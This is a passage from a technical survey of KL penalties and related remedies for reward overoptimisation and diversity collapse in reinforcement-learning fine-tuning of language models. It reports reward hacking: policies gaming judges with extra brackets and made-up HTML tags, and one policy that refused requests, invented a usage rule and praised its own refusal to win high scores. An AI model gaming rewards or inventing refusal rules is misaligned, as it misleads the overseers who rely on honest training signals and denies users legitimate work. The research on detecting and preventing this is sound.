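where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. (The formula fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d^* = a/b - 1$, with height $b\,d^*$. The peak is broad. At half the best KL the formula gives 95% of the best gain, and at twice the best KL it gives 92%. At about 7.4 times the best KL, the whole gain has gone. A developer who misses the best KL by a factor of two therefore loses little, but a factor of ten is disastrous.

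Larger proxies had a lower $b$ and almost the same $a$, which moved the peak to a higher KL and a higher gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better score and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. In these experiments, the distance a policy could safely move depended mainly on the quality of the proxy.

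Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its gold score followed a slightly different curve, $d(a - bd)$. They chose this form using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then checked it at 60,000, where the KL is about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, and its gold score began to fall at a higher KL. A safe KL for one method is therefore a poor guide for the other.

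### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Those runs had no explicit KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run early.

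The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but left the gold score unchanged, so the gap between the two grew. A developer who saw only the proxy score would have thought the penalty was improving the policy.

The theory of reference resets gives a reason to expect this equivalence. If PPO's updates behaved like ideal rounds with a moving reference, an unpenalised run would pass through the same policies that different fixed penalties produce. Gao and colleagues did not know why PPO's implicit limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

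Even if a KL penalty and early stopping produce the same policies, a penalised run stays where it is once it has converged, while an unpenalised run continues past the peak in true value unless someone stops it. Choosing either the penalty coefficient or the stopping time still requires some measurement of true value.

Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They had mostly used default PPO settings and suggested that other settings might show different trends.

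### Later scaling studies

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods train without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these methods also overoptimise. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ and three loss functions. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

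Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, under all three losses. Runs with weak penalties often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The curve from reinforcement learning fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in the square root of KL fit about equally well, so the results are better evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

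Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured distance with an approximation of forward KL instead of reverse KL. In the usual DPO pipeline, the reference has already learned to imitate the preferred responses, so the average fall in those responses' log-probability approximates $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi)$. Win rates rose and then fell as this quantity grew, which is some evidence that the pattern does not depend on the direction of the KL.

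Model size mattered more here than it had for Gao and colleagues. At the same $\beta$, the smallest model moved much further from the reference and showed overoptimisation almost at once. The largest model showed little or none under IPO, a loss that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses. The two sets of results may be consistent, because in direct methods the policy also serves as the reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and larger reward models had helped in the earlier experiments.

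Rafailov and colleagues also added a correction for length, since longer answers are known to win comparisons even when they are no better. The correction improved length-adjusted win rates, but overoptimisation continued and may have become worse.

**The amount of preference data.** In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, behind the proxy. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. A policy that moves $K$ nats from the reference can then gain at most

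$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit is the square-root bound that holds for any light-tailed reward. The second comes from the data: $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Once $K$ reaches roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further cannot help, because the comparisons cannot identify better responses.

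On this account, extra data justifies only a slightly weaker penalty. Ten times as many comparisons allow about 2.3 more nats of KL. If every response suits every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the maximum gain by 11%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They optimised with best-of-n sampling and by tilting the reference policy toward high-scoring responses, both of which use KL more efficiently than reinforcement learning. A developer therefore can't use $\log M$ directly as the KL budget for a reinforcement learning run, although the formula helps explain how that budget should grow with data.

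### Coefficient sweeps in 2026

**A language model as judge.** In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a policy hacked its judge in a similar way at every KL coefficient they tested: 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, was trained with GRPO on scores from 0 to 9. A fine-tuned Qwen3-14B gave these scores without reasoning first. It had been trained on data labelled by the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which served as the gold judge. The gold judge's scores for the policy fell at every coefficient.

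According to the text, policies earned high scores from the training judge when the coefficient was above 0.01, although a stronger penalty should make high scores harder to reach. "Above" may be a mistake for "below". If so, the more strongly penalised policies hacked but gained less from it.

GRPO's reward scaling makes the failure less surprising. If the judge only approved or rejected each response, GRPO with its usual penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ would settle with at least 90% of the probability on approved responses, however rare they were at the start. Coefficients in the common range failed in the sweep, but this doesn't rule out success with coefficients of 1 or 3. A policy trained with so strong a penalty might also learn very little.

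Larger judges delayed the hacking without preventing it. Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring earned high gold scores as well, but Liu, Yu and colleagues found a new exploit when they read the Llama policy's responses. The policy refused the request, invented a usage rule that forbade it, and then praised its own refusal. The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark.

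Those runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would have blocked the exploit. But they show a weakness in every experiment of this design. A gold model is also a proxy, and a policy can find responses that both models score too highly. Gao and colleagues had listed correlation between reward models as a reason their synthetic results might not transfer to human judgments.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts with KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. At 0.001 the gold reward collapsed. At 0.01 it peaked at a KL of about 100 nats and then fell. The policy trained at 0.01 beat human-written summaries 21.0% of the time, only slightly more than the 15.7% before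 reinforcement learning.

That peak also illustrates why the data-based budget doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. The largest preference dataset Ono and colleagues tried had 2.3 million pairs, for which $\log M$ is only 14.6 nats.

Their sweep probably stopped too low. Ackermann and colleagues trained the same base model on the same task with Dr. GRPO, and used the same gold model. They tried coefficients from 0.03 to 0.08, and the best win rate was 62.2%. The two studies may have differed in the amount of preference data and the length of training, so the coefficient may not explain the whole 41-point gap. Still, the comparison suggests that a coefficient a few times larger can turn a nearly useless run into a good one.

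A stronger penalty can also do harm by preserving hacks. Li and colleagues tested a penalty in their single-digit multiplication task, in the condition where the checker accepts each designated wrong answer on only one problem. Without the penalty, training suppressed these hacks and accuracy reached 0.978. At $\beta = 0.3$, the hacks made up the same share of accepted answers as in the reference policy, and accuracy was only 0.821.

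The reverse KL formula predicts this result closely. At $\beta = 0.3$ and with 0/1 rewards, it multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by 28. Applied to the answer frequencies that the starting model learned to imitate, it predicts that about 82% of answers will be correct, 11% will exploit the checker and 7% will be rejected. The penalty therefore worked as designed. It held the policy to the reference's mixture of right answers and hacks, which was worse than the mixture training would have reached without the penalty.

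Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference's mixture is better than the trained policy's, so it would be useful in the runs where training amplified a hack. The model was tiny and the experimenters had planted the hacks, so the numbers should not carry over to large models.

### Reliable and unreliable rewards

The clearest test of when a penalty helps comes from Ackermann and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school maths problems with two kinds of reward. One came from a rule that checked the final answer, and the other from a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was given the correct answer and graded the response. Both rewards included bonuses for correct formatting. The table gives true accuracy on test problems.

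| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.05$ | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's performance by eight percentage points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. With the judge, the penalty kept the larger model from failing almost completely. Policies trained without a penalty had learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags.

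The last row is the remedy that Ackermann and colleagues propose in place of the KL penalty. They argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the model's parameters makes the reward drop. Gradient regularisation steers training away from such peaks by penalising the squared length of the gradient. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient on a batch of responses.
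2. Move the parameters a tiny distance along it.
3. Compute the gradient again on the same responses.
4. Use the change between the two gradients to estimate how to shrink the gradient, and add that correction to the update.

The second gradient adds little time to each step, because generating responses takes most of it. In one set-up, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, while the update took 0.15 seconds with gradient regularisation and 0.06 without.

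The table probably exaggerates the advantage of gradient regularisation over the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either regulariser for these maths runs, and they tried a second learning rate only for gradient regularisation. The comparison is fairer in their instruction-following experiments, where they tuned the learning rate and the strength of each method. GPT-4.1 Nano judged the responses in those experiments against reference answers.

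| Training | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation still outperformed the KL penalty, though by smaller margins in the two smaller models. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline twice more for the 1.5B model, with new reward models, gradient regularisation did better by 1.6 to 3.2 points each time. They acknowledge that a proxy can be wrong over a broad, flat region, and that the method would then favour that region.

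This table also conflicts with the idea that a KL penalty is merely early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. If the penalty did only that, the runs without one should have scored about as well, but they scored 4 to 9 points lower. This may be because their algorithm made a single update on each batch and so had no clipping, whereas Gao and colleagues used PPO. With neither a penalty nor clipping, a run may follow a worse path from the start, and it may also pass its peak too quickly for early stopping to catch.

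### Other remedies

Ono and colleagues look for individual responses on which the reward model is unreliable. The sign of a response's advantage (its reward minus the group average) decides whether training makes the response more or less likely. So they ask how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change to flip that sign. For response $j$, the answer is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|},$$

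where $A_j$ is the advantage, $h_j$ is the reward model's internal representation of the response and $\bar h$ is the group's average representation. The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a response with $\Delta_j = 0.5$ keeps 60% of its weight. If $\Delta_j = 0.1$, the weight is −1, and training pushes the response in the opposite direction.

On summaries with Pythia 1B, adding reweighting to a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.01$ raised the win rate from 21.0% to 60.0%, which is no better than the 62.2% that Ackermann and colleagues got from a stronger KL penalty alone. With Qwen 1.5B on the same task, reweighting made little difference (66.0% against 66.9%). On instruction following, where ordinary training had made the same model worse than it was at the start, reweighting raised the win rate from 26.9% to 48.6%.

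Reweighting also does not replace the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.001$, the gold reward collapsed both with and without reweighting. Ono and colleagues describe the two as complementary and say that reweighting widens the range of coefficients that avoid a collapse.

Pythia 1B was trained with an ensemble of three smaller reward models that penalised responses on which the models disagreed. Its win rate was 6.1%, which was worse than with no reinforcement learning. Reward models trained on similar data can share the same errors, so they can agree on a reward that is wrong.

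**Fixing the reward.** The remedies so far leave the proxy as it is. Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If a run covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold score becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k).$$

Using two stages instead of one would raise the gain by 69% at the distance where the gain from a single stage peaks. This assumes that the fitted constants stay the same in every stage and that the stages' distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not run the stages to test either assumption.

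For automatic checkers, the equivalent is to repair the checker's mistakes. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. One removed a wrong answer that the checker had accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that differed from problem to problem. After training at a low learning rate, accuracy was 0.987 with the first repair and 0.909 with the second. At a learning rate three times higher, the gap was 38 percentage points. The checker's own reward was at least 0.973 in all these runs, so a developer who saw only the reward would not have noticed the difference in accuracy.

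### Coefficients in practice

Developers use coefficients ranging from 0.0001, in NVIDIA's long reasoning run, to 0.04, TRL's default in early 2025 for GRPO with the KL term in the loss. DeepSeek's V3.2 report suggests that mathematics may need little or no penalty.

According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty in 2025, as part of a wider trend in RLVR toward letting models move further from where they started. Other developers have kept it to stabilise training. Ackermann and colleagues give Kimi K2 as an example, although its penalty pulls the model toward a recent policy. Liu, Yu and colleagues left the penalty out of their main experiments because it did not improve results.

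The results with the rule-based maths reward suggest that dropping the penalty makes sense when the checker is reliable. Dropping it is riskier when the checker is unreliable. A November 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, which Li and colleagues cite, found that reward hacking in production training generalised into broader misalignment.

The next table sets the 2026 experiments side by side.

| Set-up | Reward scale | Place of the KL term | $\beta$ | Outcome |
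|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, judge without reasoning | 0 to 9, divided by group standard deviation | Loss | 0.001 to 0.1 | Hacking at every value |
| Pythia 1B, summaries | Learned score | Reward | 0.01 | 21.0% win rate |
| Pythia 1B, summaries | Learned score | Loss | 0.03 to 0.08 | 62.2% win rate at the best value |
| Qwen 1.5B, maths with a weak judge | 0 to 2, plus format bonuses | Loss | 0.05 | 55.5% accuracy, against 1.9% without |
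| Small transformer, multiplication | 0 or 1 | Exact KL in the objective | 0.3 | 0.821 accuracy, against 0.978 without |

### Why no coefficient carries over

Reward scale explains part of the spread in the penalty strengths that prevent reward hacking. Under reverse KL, the rank-swap threshold is the penalty coefficient below which an exploit becomes more likely than an honest answer, and it is proportional to the gap in their rewards. For an exploit that scores one point more than the honest answer and is a million times rarer under the reference policy, the threshold is 0.07. If the developer rescales rewards from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of 0 to 9, it rises to 0.65. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, also shifts the threshold and makes it change during training.

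Even on a single scale, the threshold is specific to one reference model and one reward model, and developers usually find it only after hacking has started. With a more accurate reward model, the policy can reach a larger KL before hacking starts, so the best coefficient changes whenever developers retrain the reward model.

The coefficient $\beta$ determines the final policy only if training converges. Many runs stop well before convergence, and in those runs the learning rate and the number of steps matter as much as $\beta$. A coefficient that seemed to prevent reward hacking after 500 steps may fail to prevent it after 2,000.

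Copying a target KL from another project is somewhat better than copying $\beta$, because KL does not depend on the scale of the reward. But the safe KL still depends on the proxy and the optimisation method. Each new set-up therefore needs its own sweep, with true value measured directly by human ratings or a stronger judge.

The sweep can be fairly coarse. For normally distributed rewards, the KL of the reverse KL optimum is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so changing $\beta$ by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ changes the KL by a factor of two. If each coefficient in the sweep is twice the previous one, some coefficient lies within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the best. On the curve Gao and colleagues fitted, that coefficient would give at least 92% of the best possible gain if training converges. The sweep also has to extend far enough, and the Pythia 1B sweep, which ended at 0.01, apparently did not.

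## How strong a penalty preserves diversity

A stronger KL penalty helps a lot to prevent degenerate text and helps somewhat to preserve existing abilities, but it does almost nothing to make a rare good answer more common. Researchers call all three failures "collapse", which is one reason papers disagree about whether reverse KL causes collapse and whether forward KL fixes it.

### Three kinds of collapse and their measures

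**Concentration on one good answer** means, in the running example, always giving A and never B. Measuring it directly requires a task whose good answers the experimenter can list. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* uses the recovery rate, the share of all acceptable answers that appear among a model's samples.

Fine-tuning can leave a model unable to solve problems it used to solve. *The Choice of Divergence* takes the problems the original model solved at least once in eight attempts and reports the share that the trained model still solves, called the keep rate. Even an unchanged model would score below 100%. For example, if it solves a problem in 10% of attempts, it has only a 57% chance of solving that problem at least once in eight new attempts.

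Entropy is a poor guide to whether a model's text has degenerated, because degenerate text can have low entropy, as when a model repeats one string, or high entropy, as when it writes random words. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, added an entropy bonus to GRPO when training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model averaged 23.3% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 48.6% without the bonus. In their runs, the bonus made out-of-place words such as "cost" and "fine" more common in the middle of mathematical reasoning. Detecting this kind of collapse requires a score that training did not use, or someone to read the samples.

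Most papers on reasoning models report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$ for a problem that the model solves with probability $p$. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is 99.9%. If training makes it always solve one problem and never the other, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@64 falls to 50%.

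Pass@k therefore detects problems that the policy can no longer solve, but not the loss of some correct answers to a problem it still solves. A policy that always gives the correct answer A has a perfect pass@k for every $k$. With 0/1 rewards, the exact optimum under either direction of KL is at least as accurate as the reference on every prompt, so pass@k cannot fall on the training prompts if training reaches that optimum. A fall in pass@k suggests that training missed the optimum, or that learning on some prompts damaged the answers to others.

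### Forward KL on stored answers

*The Choice of Divergence* makes the strongest experimental case for forward KL. Its main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on the BIRD benchmark, then tested it on BIRD, a second query benchmark called Spider, and six sets of maths problems. The runs without a penalty used GRPO and its variant DAPO, and the table shows DAPO because the reverse KL run used the same settings. "One attempt" means always choosing the most probable next token.

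| Training | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Maths, pass@8 to pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| No penalty | 60.0% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

(Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average.) The paper attributes the loss of diversity to reverse KL, but on both query benchmarks the reverse KL run kept more of the original pass@16 than the run without a penalty. On BIRD it did as well as forward KL. The reverse KL run did worse than the run without a penalty only on maths, which it was not trained on. In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on maths, and its average pass@k was 68.0% both with reverse KL and without a penalty, and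 70.4% with forward KL.

The runs also differed in more than the direction of the divergence. The reverse KL run applied its penalty to every prompt, using the model's current samples. The forward KL method set aside the prompts that the original model solved in at least six of eight attempts, each with a correct answer from that model, and trained the new model to imitate those answers. The remaining prompts had a reward and no penalty. The paper describes this as a form of experience replay, which reduces forgetting in other experiments too.

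The two penalties may not have differed in direction. The paper implements its reverse KL baseline in the standard GRPO way. If that means using the k3 estimator in the loss, the baseline had a token-level forward KL gradient, and the experiment compared forward KL on the policy's own text with forward KL on the reference's text. Only the penalty on the reference's text can restore an answer that the policy no longer starts to write.

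The same paper reports a smaller, direct test of concentration, using a model built to answer query problems in five styles and sampling each question 32 times after training. With the reverse KL penalty, most outputs fell into a single style, while the model trained with forward KL kept much more variety. Under either penalty, equally rewarded styles keep their reference proportions at the optimum, so the concentration in one style must have come from the path of training.

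### Forward KL toward a filtered copy of the policy

Huang, Xu and colleagues also favour forward KL, but toward a different distribution. They noticed that GRPO gradually eliminates low-probability uses of words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Their method, Lp-Reg, protects such words in three steps:

1. Take the policy's next-token distribution and remove every token less than 2% as probable as the top one.
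2. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.
3. Penalise the forward KL from this filtered copy to the policy.

The penalty applies only where the sampled token is among the rarest in the batch (the lowest 1% or 0.5%, depending on the model), survived the filter, and belongs to a response with a below-average reward.

Trained on-policy, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 60.2% on the five maths benchmarks with Lp-Reg and 57.4% with GRPO. A version of Lp-Reg with reverse KL did clearly worse. This result is weak evidence about the usual penalty, because the filtered copy gives the removed tokens zero probability. That makes the reverse KL infinite, so any code for it has to cap or skip those terms.

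The forward version also fails to restore probability that a token has lost, which is the property that makes forward KL attractive. Suppose the next token is "so" with probability 0.95, "wait" with 0.04 and "cost" with 0.01. The filter removes "cost" and raises "wait" to 0.0404. The gradient then pushes the logit of "cost" down by 0.01 and that of "wait" up by only 0.0004. If "wait" later falls to 0.02, its probability in the copy falls too, so nothing pulls it back to 0.04, whereas a forward penalty toward a fixed reference would. In on-policy training, the direct effect of Lp-Reg is mostly to remove noise. This fits another of its results, that entropy exploded and accuracy collapsed without the filter.

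Huang, Xu and colleagues report accuracy, but not pass@k or the number of distinct solutions. Their results show that training can continue longer before it breaks down (3,000 steps with the 32-billion-parameter model), but not that the final model has more ways to solve a problem.

### Experiments that favour reverse KL

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* finds that reverse KL works better than forward KL for mathematics. Its method, FRPO, adds a reverse KL penalty to each token's advantage, and the penalty counts all later tokens as well. In a comparison on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the k3 estimator, reverse KL had the higher pass@16 on five of six benchmarks and averaged 52.4%, against 47.8% for forward KL. The paper attributes this to forward KL keeping entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

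The evidence for this is thin. Subtracting a baseline from the penalty, a change meant only to reduce noise, lowered the reverse KL average to 47.9%. That drop is about as large as the difference between forward and reverse KL. The forward KL estimate also used the policy's own samples, which makes it very noisy.

The paper's main results are better evidence against the claim that reverse KL causes collapse. The table gives pass@16 averaged over the six benchmarks.

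| Base model | Before training | No penalty | k3 in loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.2% | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.5% | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 55.6% | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |

At all three sizes, FRPO, whose penalty follows the gradient of reverse KL, did better than training without a penalty. None of the runs in the table fell below the base model, although 16 attempts may be too few to reveal losses on hard problems.

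### SAGE and a reshaped reference

*SAGE* (2026) argues that neither forward KL nor removing the penalty is satisfactory. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B after light supervised fine-tuning and averaged results over three sets of competition problems and five seeds.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO, usual penalty | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
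| GRPO, forward KL | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| SAGE, branch version | 28.4% | 72.9% |

Removing the penalty raised the training reward but lowered both test scores, which suggests overfitting. The evidence against forward KL is weaker, since it lowered the score by 0.1 points with one attempt and raised it by 1.3 points with 256. Both differences are small compared with the spread between seeds, which was often two to six points on a single benchmark.

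SAGE keeps the reverse KL penalty but multiplies the reference probability of each response by a guide function $q$, so the optimum becomes proportional to $q(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If $q$ were twice as large for B as for A, an optimal A-to-B ratio of 10 would fall to 5. In the branch version, $q$ grows with the policy's entropy at each position once that entropy passes a threshold. This favours responses with many uncertain decisions, but not any particular choice at those decisions.

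Keyword searches found proof by contradiction in 0.8% of correct solutions to the AIME competition problems after ordinary GRPO and in 3.3% after SAGE. But SAGE did not prevent a small loss on a model already trained for long reasoning, where pass@64 fell from 77.8% to 77.1% after GRPO and to 77.4% after SAGE.

These studies don't show that either direction reliably causes or prevents collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from theory: with a weak penalty or equal rewards, both directions tend to concentrate the target in a single high-reward region. There is better support for a difference between penalties that train on stored reference answers and penalties that use only the policy's current outputs.

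### Raising the reward of rare good answers

If the optimum keeps A ten times as probable as B, a developer who wants them to be equally common has to change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards in each batch before the usual update:

1. Choose a threshold $\tau$ and find the responses whose reward is at least $\tau$.
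2. Among these, take the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, $z$.
3. Replace the reward of every response $y$ above the threshold with $r(z) + \beta\,[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$.
4. Leave the other rewards unchanged.

In the reverse KL optimum, the bonus for a rare answer exactly offsets its lower reference probability. Suppose we remove the exploit D from the running example and give its probability to the bad answer C. A is the anchor and gets no bonus. At $\beta = 0.1$, B gets the earlier bonus of 0.23, and A and B each get half of the probability. At $\beta = 1$, B's reward becomes 3.30, and A and B each get 43%. C gets 14%, compared with 23% under the ordinary penalty, so the extra reward for B also takes probability from C.

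The bonus is specific to reverse KL. With a true forward KL penalty at $\beta = 0.1$, the same rewards would give B about 75% of the probability and A 21%, because forward KL amplifies the gap between the highest rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a second version that changes the reference probabilities as well as the rewards, and report that their approach works with both forward and reverse KL.

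MARA also can't reward an answer until the policy samples it. The untrained policy produces B in only about a third of groups of eight samples. When a group contains B but not A, B is its own anchor and gets no bonus.

In the task where both "1" and "2" are correct, nearly all ordinary runs collapsed to one answer, but many MARA runs gave the two about equally often and still earned nearly the full reward. Results on open-ended tasks were more modest. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to the RLOO algorithm, trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat data, and tested it on creative questions with a reward model they had not used in training.

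| Training | Held-out reward | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| RLOO with MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| RLOO with MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so only the forward KL version shows a fairly clear gain. A meaning-based measure of diversity was lower after every kind of training.

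One reason is that MARA equalises the probabilities of individual strings, not ideas. If one idea has a hundred wordings and another has ten, making every wording equally likely makes the first idea ten times as likely as the second. The same thing seems to have happened in SYNTH, a drug-discovery task. MARA found 4% more unique high-scoring molecules than a standard method, but the number of structurally distinct groups fell from 67 to 59.

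The size of the bonus is another risk. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response 300 nats less likely than the anchor gains 30 units of reward. If that response reaches the threshold only because the checker ignores gibberish around a correct final answer, the bonus cancels the penalty that would have kept the text fluent.

### Dividing the reward by how common the answer is

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* instead uses inverse probability scaling. Expected reward weights each answer by its probability, so common answers get larger updates. The method removes this weight by dividing each reward by the frequency of its answer in the group. Suppose a group of eight contains A seven times and B once, all with a reward of 1. Each A's reward becomes $8/7 \approx 1.14$ and B's becomes 8, so both answers contribute a total of 8.

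With no KL penalty and exact frequencies, the logit $z_i$ of answer $i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k,$$

which is zero when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. A and B would get half each. With D present, A and B would get a quarter each and D would get half, instead of everything.

This rate is the gradient of $\sum_i r_i \log p_i$, so the method amounts to minimising the forward KL from the reward-proportional distribution to the policy. Forward KL keeps every good answer in this case because the target gives them all substantial probability.

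The KL penalty is no longer needed to prevent the policy from collapsing. Instead, $\beta$ sets where the optimum falls between the reward-proportional distribution and the reference. The next table compares the exact optima for the example without D, all with a reverse KL penalty.

| Method | $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 1 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | <0.01 |
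| MARA | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| MARA | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | <0.01 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | <0.01 |

With inverse probability scaling, a stronger penalty makes the policy's probabilities less even, because it pulls the policy toward the reference, which prefers A. GRPO also normalises the scaled rewards, so its fixed points with a penalty will differ somewhat from these.

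The paper tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known, finite set of valid hypotheses. The recovery rate rose from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% on Boolean programs. All of these runs used a KL penalty toward the pretrained model. The gains are much larger than those in any experiment on the direction of KL, though the recovery rate on causal graphs varied from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the limit on small frequencies.

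The molecule results are harder to interpret. On the ALL-AMIDE task, the paper's standard baseline failed to find 100 molecules scoring above 0.80 within 5,000 evaluations. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, where the baseline and task had the same names, the baseline needed about 1,400. The set-ups must have differed, and a weak baseline may account for much of the first paper's reported gain.

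The paper's claim that collapse is inevitable under expected reward, even between equally good answers, is also too strong. Li and colleagues showed that the drift toward the more likely answer fades as the policy makes fewer mistakes.

The method depends on how the developer defines an answer. If all responses with the same final number count as one answer, the method can preserve several valid numbers but not several proofs that reach the same number. When only one number is correct, every correct response in a group gets the same scaled reward, and GRPO's normalisation then removes the scaling.

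### Penalising only part of the change

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) proposes CoKL, a penalty that covers only the proportions among correct responses. It is meant to retain abilities without penalizing the model for correcting its old mistakes.

Before training, the reference model answers a set of prompts, and the method stores the answers that the checker accepts. During training, each update raises the average log-probability of the stored correct answers and lowers that of the policy's own correct answers. The two effects cancel when both groups contain the same answers in the same proportions.

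Suppose that among its correct answers, the policy gives A 99% of the time and B 1%, while the stored proportions are 91% and 9%. The update pushes A down and B up, each with a force of about 0.08. Plain imitation of stored answers only pushes answers up, so it also raises accuracy on those prompts.

If the policy produces no correct answer in a group, the update has nothing to lower and becomes plain imitation. This makes the update stronger when an ability has almost disappeared. The paper reports that, across several model sizes, the method balanced new learning and retained abilities better than other penalties did.

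CoKL puts no restriction on wrong answers, so they can become degenerate. Like any method that relies on stored answers, it can preserve only what the reference got right on the prompts the developer included.

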